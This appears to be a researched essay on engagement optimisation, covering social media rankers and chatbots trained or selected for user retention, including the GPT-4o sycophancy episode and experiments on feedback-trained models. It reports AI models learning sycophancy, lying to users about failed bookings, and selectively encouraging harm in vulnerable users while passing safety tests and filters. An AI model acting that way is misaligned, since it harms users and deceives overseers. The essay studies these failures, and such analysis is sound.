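In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the ranking steps most large platforms share. A fast filter cuts the pool to a few hundred candidates. The software scores each one with the weighted sum of predicted actions that Eckles described to the Senate subcommittee, then adjusts the order, for example so that one author does not fill the screen.

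A model predicts those actions from how similar people responded to similar posts. Most of its information is past behaviour. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Engineers add very little theory of what makes a good recommendation.

The company chooses the actions and their weights, while the model learns which posts draw those actions. In 2010, Facebook's engineers set by hand how much a photo should count compared with text. After machine learning replaced that system, the model could favour photos for one person and events for another without anyone having to set those preferences. The weights are designed behaviour, but the kinds of post that rank higher under them may be a discovered strategy. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate (the share of people shown an item who click on it)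 until 2012, and clickbait thumbnails became common. It then switched to expected watch time.

### The titles that LessWrong's recommender found

LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI. In 2024 its team tried out an outside company's recommender on the front page, because the existing list favoured recent posts with many votes and the team wanted readers to find good older ones. The recommender received data on whether a reader clicked on a post, whether they scrolled to the comments, and how they voted.

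*Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, by a member of the team, describes a test of a recommender for the LessWrong front page. Click-through was 20–30% higher in a randomly chosen test group than in the control group. Closer inspection showed that the recommender was giving people the most clickbait-like posts on the site, with titles such as "If you weren't such an idiot...", and kept repeating the posts at the top of its list.

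The team made the recommendations rotate and required half of them to be more than a year old, 30% to be between 30 days and a year old, and only 20% to be newer. Click-through fell, but the team kept the limits. Votes did not help separate good posts from clickbait, because readers voted on clickbait at least as much as on good posts and seldom voted on old posts. The team ended up judging the recommender partly by click-through and partly by reading its choices. According to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, the feed the team eventually made standard draws only half its posts from the recommender.

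This is a clear case of people noticing and rejecting a strategy that a recommender discovered. No one at LessWrong had asked for provocative titles, and the team did not know which algorithms the supplier used. The recommender would have passed an A/B test that measured only click-through. The evidence is one team member's informal account, which gives no group sizes and relies on the team's own idea of clickbait. The outcome was foreseeable, since YouTube had the same problem more than a decade earlier, and the team member remarked on how closely it matched the standard warnings about optimisers. Nothing in the account suggests that readers' tastes changed; the recommender only selected which existing titles they saw.

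### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Adam Mosseri, who ran Facebook's feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that it would rank posts from friends and family above those from publishers and favour posts that start conversations. He added that Facebook would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but to value that time more.

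Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported a second motive, based on internal documents, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. It created a metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI), which gave points for each kind of response and multiplied them according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The table gives the main weights and what happened to them.

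| Response to a post | Weight in 2018 | Weight by late 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad", "angry") | 5, later 4 | 1.5, then 0 for "angry" and 2 for "love" and "sad" |
| Reshare without added text | 5 | 1.5 |
| Substantial reshare | 30 | 1.5 |
| Substantial comment | 30 | still far above the rest |

A made-up example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a viewer has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of adding an emoji and a 0.5% chance of writing a comment. With the 2018 weights, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.40. A political argument has a 3% chance of a like, a 3% chance of an emoji and a 2% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.03 + 0.15 + 0.60 = 0.78. The viewer is more than twice as likely to respond to the photo, but the ranker puts the argument first.

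The change worked on some of Facebook's own measures. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Tests in August 2018 showed that the decline in comments had slowed and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. But many users the company surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and political parties had also started optimising, by trying different posts and keeping the kinds that spread furthest. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. The head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained that its staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. It does not require viewers' tastes to change, because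 the ranker and the publishers only have to find what people already respond to.

The harm was a side effect, but a Facebook employee had warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*). In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news.

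The company's response at least partly meets the test for an adopted strategy. Staff had identified one component, called downstream MSI, which promoted posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. In spring 2020, Facebook weakened this component for posts about health and civic matters, after early tests showed that doing so reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook's leadership therefore knew what the component did, had a way to remove it, and kept it for most content. In 2021 the company began testing a wider reduction for political posts.

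After Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and according to one document their activity did not change. In early 2021, Narayanan writes, Facebook also used surveys to train a model that identified posts people considered "bad for the world". But demoting those posts made people open the app less often, so the company released a weaker version.

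Some of Facebook's safeguards failed because a few posts scored as high as a billion points, while the average post scored a few hundred. One way of demoting a harmful post was to halve its score, but this made no difference if the post still had half a billion points. Live video, which Facebook wanted people to adopt, could carry a weight of up to 600, and this helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast.

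The documents are strong evidence of what staff found and what executives decided, but weaker evidence of the effect on politics, since parties were reporting their own behaviour and BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that press coverage made the formula look like a plan to promote anger, when the extra weight applied to all five new emoji. The objection is fair, because Facebook chose to reward strong responses and then found out which posts produced them.

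Changing the weights could also move the problem elsewhere. When Facebook cut the weight on reshares in 2020, it left the weight on comments high. Narayanan thinks this probably helped posts written to provoke comments, though he says nobody has been able to check.

### When people's choices mislead the platform

Facebook's surveys and engagement figures gave conflicting evidence about whether the feed had improved. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model of how this can happen even when a platform cares only about its users' happiness. It compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

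The model gives each user an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each post, the impulsive side moves straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides whether to continue. After each post, the thoughtful side still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it, but the impulsive side may keep going. On average, the user sees 1/(1 − q) posts that they wanted and p/(1 − p) that they did not.

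Suppose a wanted post is worth 1.5, and the time each post takes would be worth 1 if the user spent it elsewhere. The user then gains 0.5 from each wanted post and loses 1 on each unwanted post.

| Version of the feed | p | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 5 | 1 | 6 | +1.5 |
| More satisfying posts | 50% | 6 | 1 | 7 | +2.0 |
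| More compulsive posts | 67% | 5 | 2 | 7 | +0.5 |
| Even more compulsive posts | 75% | 5 | 3 | 8 if the user came | −0.5 |

The two versions with a session length of seven look the same in an A/B test that measures how long people stay, even though one makes users better off and the other makes them worse off. If the company keeps making changes that leave users worse off, engagement rises until the user's thoughtful side expects a loss from every visit. In the model, the user then stops coming at all, which may explain why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts.

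Engagement works well as a proxy when a platform's content mostly varies in how satisfying it is, and badly when it mostly varies in how compulsive it is. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a platform can learn which case applies by collecting a small amount of other data about its users. Their model is theoretical, and these numbers don't come from a test on a real platform. It also holds the user's preferences fixed, so the harm it describes comes from a feed appealing to impulses people already have.

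### Russell's argument that rankers change people

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a stronger claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that the way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is to change users' preferences so that their behaviour becomes more predictable, rather than just to show them what they like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he blames this process for real political damage. The argument has four steps:

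1. A ranker maximises clicks over time, not just the next click.
2. Predictable users click more, because the ranker can give them what they will choose.
3. What people see can make them more predictable, for example by making their politics more extreme.
4. A good enough optimiser will therefore learn to change people in this way.

Making users more predictable helps the ranker only if they come to click reliably on something it can supply, since someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to the platform. There is also some evidence against the example of extreme politics. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, cite findings that strong partisans are more likely than moderates to read material from the other side. That would make them harder to serve with a simple rule,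 although they may read such material to attack it.

Russell's claim that people can be made more predictable is easy to confuse with several weaker ones. Suppose a viewer watches more and more videos about chess. The recommender may have found an existing interest. It may have introduced the viewer to a new channel, which changes their information but not necessarily their taste. Or repeated viewing may have made them like chess more than they otherwise would have. Russell means only this last possibility. A ranker can also make its audience more predictable without changing anyone, if the people whose choices it predicts badly stop visiting. In all four cases the company would record a more predictable audience and more clicks per visit.

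### Which rankers look far enough ahead

A ranker gains from changing viewers only if its objective includes their later clicks. Suppose a viewer clicks on 12% of calm posts, whatever they have seen before. They click on 10% of angry posts at first, but each angry post they see raises that rate by 0.1 percentage points. A ranker that maximises only the chance of the next click will always show a calm post, and will get 12 clicks from 100 posts. A ranker that maximises total clicks over the 100 posts will show only angry ones, and will get about 15. It will get fewer clicks than the first ranker on each of the first 20 posts, and its total will catch up only after 41. By the end, the viewer will click on angry posts twice as often as they did at the start.

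Many feeds predict responses to one post at a time, so their training does not reward them for influencing what a viewer does later. Facebook's downstream MSI did predict later responses, but from a chain of other people rather than from the same viewer. Rankers trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement can be rewarded for the later effects of what they show a viewer now. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and a colleague (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, name YouTube and Meta among the companies that have led work on reinforcement learning for recommendation.

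A short-sighted ranker may also stop being short-sighted when a company adds a second layer of optimisation. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the score. They call it revealed if the learner would acquire that behaviour given enough training, and hidden if it would not. The learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, because the behaviour is too hard to learn or because another behaviour scores higher.

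To test this, Krueger and colleagues built a game in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating scores half a point less than defecting in the current round but adds one point in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. They set the program to maximise only its score in the current round, which favours defecting. With ordinary training, it almost always defected, as intended.

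They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with altered copies of the best fifth. Many of the learners began to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. This outer loop selected learners over a longer period, so it favoured those that happened to give up immediate reward for more later. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more likely. One common learning method failed the test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs it cooperated 80–90% of the time, because its own pattern of behaviour made cooperation coincide with good rewards.

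Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing an article increases interest in its topic and users leave if they dislike what they see. With 20 learners and population-based training, the recommenders became accurate faster, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The difference appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so weak ones did not exploit the effect. Moving learners between copies of the environment removed the problem in the simple games but not in the news simulation.

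An A/B test that runs for weeks is also an outer loop. A company may train a ranker on single clicks and then release whichever version brings the most people back after a month. If one version happens to change people in a profitable way, the test will favour it. But companies compare far fewer versions than an automated search would, so the pressure towards such a strategy is probably weak.

This creates a dilemma for anyone trying to fix a short-term proxy. One LessWrong reader suggested rewarding the recommender when people returned to the site a week, a month or a quarter later, and thought reinforcement learning might suit the task. That would probably discourage clickbait, but it would also reward the recommender for the first time for cultivating habits in its readers.

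Carroll and colleagues simulated this incentive. Each user's preferences could shift as they learned what the recommender offered, and users with certain preferences chose less randomly, which made them easier to satisfy. The researchers compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one trained by reinforcement learning over a longer horizon.

| Measure (higher is better) | Immediate engagement | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
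|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by users' current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value of the same content, by their original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by the preferences they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender gained 31% more engagement, but the content it showed had no value by users' original standards. It had moved almost all of them to one region of preference space. The short-sighted recommender moved them in the same direction, though less strongly, so removing the incentive to change people does not guarantee that they stay the same. The version that was penalised for showing content users would not have valued under their original or "natural" preferences gave up nearly a third of the engagement and avoided the extreme shift.

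These results show that the argument is coherent and that ordinary training methods can find the strategy, but not that the strategy is common. Carroll and colleagues built a world in which users' preferences could change and some preferences produced more reward. They say they chose a setting where a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and that real settings need not have this property.

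### What experiments on real feeds found

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Sashrika Pandey, Smitha Milli, Carroll and others, reports a field experiment that tested parts of the argument on Twitter users. The researchers pre-registered the study, fixing their analysis in advance. Participants rated tweets that the engagement ranker had chosen for them and tweets from a chronological feed of accounts they followed. Of the political tweets that the ranker chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranker's choices, and did not prefer its political tweets to those in the chronological feed.

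The audit is good evidence that ranking by engagement amplifies divisive posts and that clicks can differ from what people say they want, as in the model of the impulsive user. It does not show that the ranker changed anyone's lasting preferences, because participants reported how individual tweets made them feel, and nobody followed up to see whether the participants became more predictable.

Before and after the 2020 US election, academics and researchers at Meta ran experiments on consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological feed for a randomly chosen group (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). Over three months, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The share of political content rose by about 15% on Facebook and 5%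 on Instagram. Political polarisation and knowledge did not change significantly. Two companion experiments on Facebook, one removing reshared posts and the other cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third, also found no measurable effect on polarisation.

These experiments count against the claim that a feed can have a large effect on people's political attitudes within a few months. The rise in political content also fits poorly with the idea that Facebook's ranker was steering people towards politics in 2020. But the participants had already used ranked feeds for years, and if those feeds had changed them, three months without ranking might not have changed them back.

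A later experiment found an effect by reranking one kind of content. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, gave 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) a browser extension during the 2024 election campaign that moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down their feeds. After ten days, participants shown fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those shown more felt about two points colder. This supports the claim that what people see can change them, at least slightly and for a short time. The researchers chose which posts to move, so the experiment does not show that a ranker optimising engagement would learn to change viewers in this way.

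In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned active US users of X to its ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Moving users from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and shifted opinions on some current issues in a conservative direction. Moving users the other way had no comparable effect, probably because the ranker had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. Neither switch significantly changed party identification or hostility between parties.

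This asymmetry makes the 2020 results weaker evidence that ranking has no effect, because removing a ranker does not reverse everything it did. It also shows how a feed can influence a person's later feeds through the accounts they follow. This lasting change in behaviour could come from discovering new accounts rather than acquiring new tastes. The asymmetry does not show that the change in opinions improved the ranker's performance, or that training selected for that change.

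### The sceptics' case

Sceptics usually accept that a sufficiently capable system could learn to change its users. They doubt that present systems do, because matching posts to people's existing tastes is a much easier way to raise clicks. Matching can still improve a lot. Narayanan reports that people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and only a little over 5% even on TikTok. To learn to change users' tastes instead, a ranker would have to detect a small, slow change in a person's tastes among the random variation in their clicks, and then connect it to posts they saw weeks earlier.

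They also point out that the known harms have simpler explanations. LessWrong's clickbait and Facebook's divisive posts can be explained by how people already respond to content and by publishers adapting. Political polarisation in the United States was growing for decades before Facebook existed, as the company's spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz. It would take strong evidence to show that ranking, rather than those older causes, produced changes on the scale Russell describes.

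Stray and colleagues reach a more cautious version of this view by treating the problem as a loop. What people engage with affects what the system shows them, which affects what they think, which affects what they engage with next. Only the first link depends mainly on the algorithm. Stray and colleagues find some evidence for each link, but the effects tend to be small or to depend on circumstances, and studies measure them so differently that the results are hard to combine into a complete loop. For example, political advertising has small effects on how people vote, and people's tendency to choose material they agree with is usually weak.

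Even if the average effect is small, a few people may change a great deal while most do not change at all, or many small effects may add up over years. A ranker could also exploit an effect too small for researchers to detect, because it can learn from far more people than any survey reaches. This answers the objection about noise only for systems that track long-term outcomes, and it remains unconfirmed.

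The experiments so far compare ranked feeds with chronological ones, or feeds with more and less of some kind of content. A direct test of Russell's argument would compare a ranker that plans over weeks with one that predicts only the next click, on the same platform with the same posts available. Afterwards, both groups would see the same random selection of posts. If the first group's choices had become narrower and easier to predict than the second group's, and its members had not left in greater numbers, the ranker would have changed its viewers and not just served them better.

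## Chatbots trained or chosen for bringing users back

A chatbot writes each reply and can fit the wording to the reader, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts. An optimiser that rewards return visits therefore has many more ways to raise its score with a chatbot. Companies optimise chatbots this way in training, by rewarding replies that users respond to, and before release, by running A/B tests and keeping the version that scores best.

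### Chai's reward for a conversation that continues

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, and it openly aimed to keep them talking. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started from a version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, already fine-tuned on novels. They labelled its replies by what users did next, rather than paying people to rate them. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it, so only the last reply in each conversation counted as a failure. A later version counted the last two replies as failures.

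A smaller model learned to predict this label from the recent conversation and a proposed reply. In the live app, the chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. Picking the best of four applies two bits of optimisation pressure per reply, so a conversation with 20 replies received 40 bits. The label is also biased, because a reply that gives a user what they came for counts as a failure if the user then says goodnight and goes to bed.

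In one 30-day test, the team assigned separate groups of new users to versions of a chatbot whose reward models were trained on different labels. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies that users asked to regenerate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
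| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether users would accept a reply raised retention twice as much as predicting whether they would keep talking, though it barely lengthened conversations. Conversation length was a poor proxy even for the company's commercial goal. Each retention figure had a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

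The abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer and links them to retention gains of more than 30%. But the 30% gain comes from the test in the table, where conversations grew by 16.8%. The largest increase in length that Irvine and colleagues report in detail for a reward model alone is 51%. Choosing from 16 replies instead of 4 added about 14%, and the two gains multiplied together make 71%, which may be the source of the 70% figure. The paper also contains unfilled placeholders such as "X%" where results should be, so its numbers need some caution. The retention gains are relative. If 10 in 100 new users had come back on day 30 before, about 13 would with the best reward model.

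Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, requests for new replies, star ratings and retention. They did not report what the winning replies were like or whether users were better off. The reward model may have given higher scores to replies that were funnier, more flirtatious or ended on a cliffhanger, and any of these would have improved the same measures. The company chose the goal, but nobody outside it can tell what kind of reply the reward model favoured. In the 2025 audit of how companion apps respond to farewells, Chai had the lowest share of manipulative replies among the five apps that produced any. This is weak evidence that the reward model did not favour manipulation, because the company may have changed its models since.

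Meta later pursued the same goal on a larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built to increase the breadth and depth of engagement. Meta could not train on those metrics directly, so it paid trained annotators to rank replies by how engaging they were, and used the rankings as the main reward. It also trained models to predict user behaviour, such as answering within ten minutes or adding a thumbs-up. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public beat the baseline, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

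Nie and colleagues anticipated some of the shortcuts an optimiser might find. They filtered out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long or cheerful replies. Data on users' behaviour was harder to use because it stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. They tried to predict five kinds of behaviour but ended up using only two, continuing the conversation and giving a thumbs-up, to select training examples.

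### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's difficulties with users' ratings came to light after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The balance between these signals shapes the model's behaviour, much as the weights in a social media feed shape what it shows. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

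A made-up example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings make up 15% of the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.67 and the flattering one 0.545. The flattering answer scores higher once ratings make up more than 40%. Three changes that each shifted 15% of the weight towards what users like in the moment would together make the flattering answer win, though none of them would do so alone.

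OpenAI's automated tests of the new model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talked to the model to judge its manner, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the favourable results against a few testers' unease, and it decided to release the model.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Besides flattering people, the new model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about a day. OpenAI later promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests look good.

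*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose the GPT-4o update. Engineers built many versions, narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure inside the company.

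The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy in HH before the launch. That team found the model too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. In both accounts, people noticed something wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics.

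### How far the flattery was a discovery

It is fairly clear that OpenAI did not ask for flattery. Its published guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, told them to avoid sycophancy, but training led them to flatter because it raised the score.

OpenAI's rollback reversed several changes at once, so outsiders cannot check whether changing the objective alone would have removed the flattery. OpenAI's engineers, who had access to the training records, traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. But the version they restored, called GG, was one of the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, said had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The new thumbs-up signal therefore probably amplified an existing tendency.

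Nobody at OpenAI seems to have predicted how sycophantic HH would be, but people had already warned about sycophancy. A researcher had described the danger of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's own staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but the company had not checked for it. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back presented risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

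OpenAI withdrew HH within days, so it never adopted HH's flattery as a strategy. GG is a less clear case. According to the Times, the company knew that GG was too agreeable but kept it as the default to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. This is weaker evidence of optimising for return visits than if OpenAI had kept the flattery because it brought people back. The Times also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases, some of which led to lawsuits, do not show how much of the harm came from the April update or from optimising for return visits.

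### An A/B test as a slow optimiser

Choosing HH was itself a step of optimisation, separate from the training that produced it. Companies update chatbots often, and a change meant for one behaviour usually alters others, since even one new line in the standing instructions affects how the model handles every question. If a company releases only the updates that raise return visits, its chatbot will tend to pick up whatever behaviour brings people back, even if no engineer trains it on retention.

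Users will return to a more useful chatbot, but usefulness is hard to improve, and there are easier ways to keep them. The model can agree with them, end every answer with another question, or bluff when it does not know the answer so that they do not try a rival product.

Each A/B test applies little selection pressure, because a decision to release or reject one update supplies at most one bit. Fifty such decisions apply no more pressure than Chai's reward model did in 25 replies, so A/B testing has probably done little to shape chatbots' behaviour so far. That could change if companies begin to generate and test variants automatically.

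A few bits of selection can still matter after training has shaped most of a model's behaviour. If OpenAI tested eight finalists, for example, choosing one applied three bits of selection. That could not have produced the flattery in HH, but it was enough to pick the most flattering finalist. The test also failed as a check on training because it had the same fault. Thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and next-day returns all record whether people liked the chatbot at the time, so a model that learned to please people in training would also do well in the test.

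### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

Some months before HH, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when training on user ratings goes much further. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in almost every case. In each round, the model held conversations, and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated ones. They repeated this until satisfaction stopped rising. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, uses single replies marked good or bad, the same form as the thumbs-up data companies receive.

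Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers built four settings, each with its own weakness in the feedback.

| Setting | Weakness in the simulated feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Users want support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, and reward it | To encourage the wish and sometimes advise on carrying it out |
| Booking a trip | Users cannot see that the booking tool has failed, and mark the model down if it admits this | To lie that the booking worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
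| Advice on a risky choice | Users who choose the harmful action enjoy it at first and rate the rest of the conversation higher | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge them towards it |
| Political questions | Users reward agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. The method only samples the model's own replies and reinforces the higher-rated ones, with no special means of exploring new behaviour. Small differences between ordinary replies were evidently enough to produce the harmful behaviour. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

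Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by assuming that most users would reward honest advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encouraged them, while continuing to give everyone else appropriate advice.

A made-up example shows why training would produce this behaviour. Suppose most users rate honest advice 0.8 on average and harmful encouragement 0.1, while the vulnerable 2% rate honest advice 0.3 and harmful encouragement 0.9.

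| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.790 |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 0.116 |
| Honest with most, harmful encouragement for the 2% | 0.802 |

Encouraging everyone would greatly lower the rating, so the model has to tell users apart to get the highest score. The gain over honesty is only 0.012, so a company looking at the average would see a slight improvement and have little reason to investigate. HH flattered people in general, and vocal users noticed within a weekend. A model that misbehaved with one user in 50 might go unnoticed for much longer.

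The experiment made vulnerable users easy to identify, because their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The researchers report that the results held without that hint, as long as some cue distinguished the two groups. A real chatbot with a memory of past conversations would have many such cues.

### Safeguards that partly backfired

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. This did little to reduce it, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. The model's scores on safety tests did improve, so a developer relying on them might have concluded that the problem was solved.

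A second model, GPT-4o-mini, also read the conversations and removed the harmful ones from training. This filtering often helped, but none of the four versions tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. That behaviour is harder for a filter to catch, because a sensible assistant might do the same. In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised most of the bad conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations it had let through.

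Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed no difference from the original model when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The tests did not include the kind of user who triggered the behaviour. When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches an answer, so this is weak evidence about what it intended.

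The main limit on all of these findings is that no real person gave any feedback. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad behaviour, and they describe the setup for risky choices as unrealistic. Their experiments show that training can find and exploit users who reward manipulation, if such users exist, but not how many real people would give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encouraged a relapse. Williams and colleagues argue that a very small minority would be enough. They also point to a lower-stakes study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on real people's ratings taught models to mislead the raters about facts and code.

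When the researchers rewarded the chatbots for outcomes up to ten steps ahead, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not rise much beyond what they saw with one or two steps. They blame their weak optimiser and expect better methods to change the result. Longer planning did make manipulation worse for the simulated content recommenders.

### Romantic messages in real conversations

Conversation logs show what users respond to, but not what a model was rewarded for. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained the logs of 19 people who, by their own or their family's account, had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. In a delusional spiral, a person's false beliefs grow over long exchanges in which the chatbot often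 reinforces them. Some users came to believe that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or that the chatbot was conscious.

The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and used a language model to find them in the logs. In a sample they checked, the model's labels matched the human majority about 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and in 21.2% the chatbots presented themselves as sentient.

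Moore and colleagues then estimated how many messages remained in a conversation after each kind of message, adjusting for how far along the conversation was. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or told users that their ideas had grand significance. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages.

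Romantic replies may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached to the chatbot may have both written romantic messages and stayed longer. The logs are not enough to separate these explanations, and they contain no comparison group of ordinary users.

A reward model like Chai's, which learns to predict whether the user will answer, might favour romantic replies whether romance causes people to stay or only accompanies attachment. If users answer more often when a conversation is romantic, a romantic draft will tend to score higher. Only a live test would distinguish the two cases, because choosing romantic replies will lengthen conversations, and so survive an A/B test, only if romance causes people to stay. The correlation therefore identifies something that an optimiser could exploit if it turns out to be causal, but it does not show that any company's training rewarded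 romantic messages. The chatbots may have picked up romance from the stories in their training data and followed the user's lead.

### What people choose when they can compare

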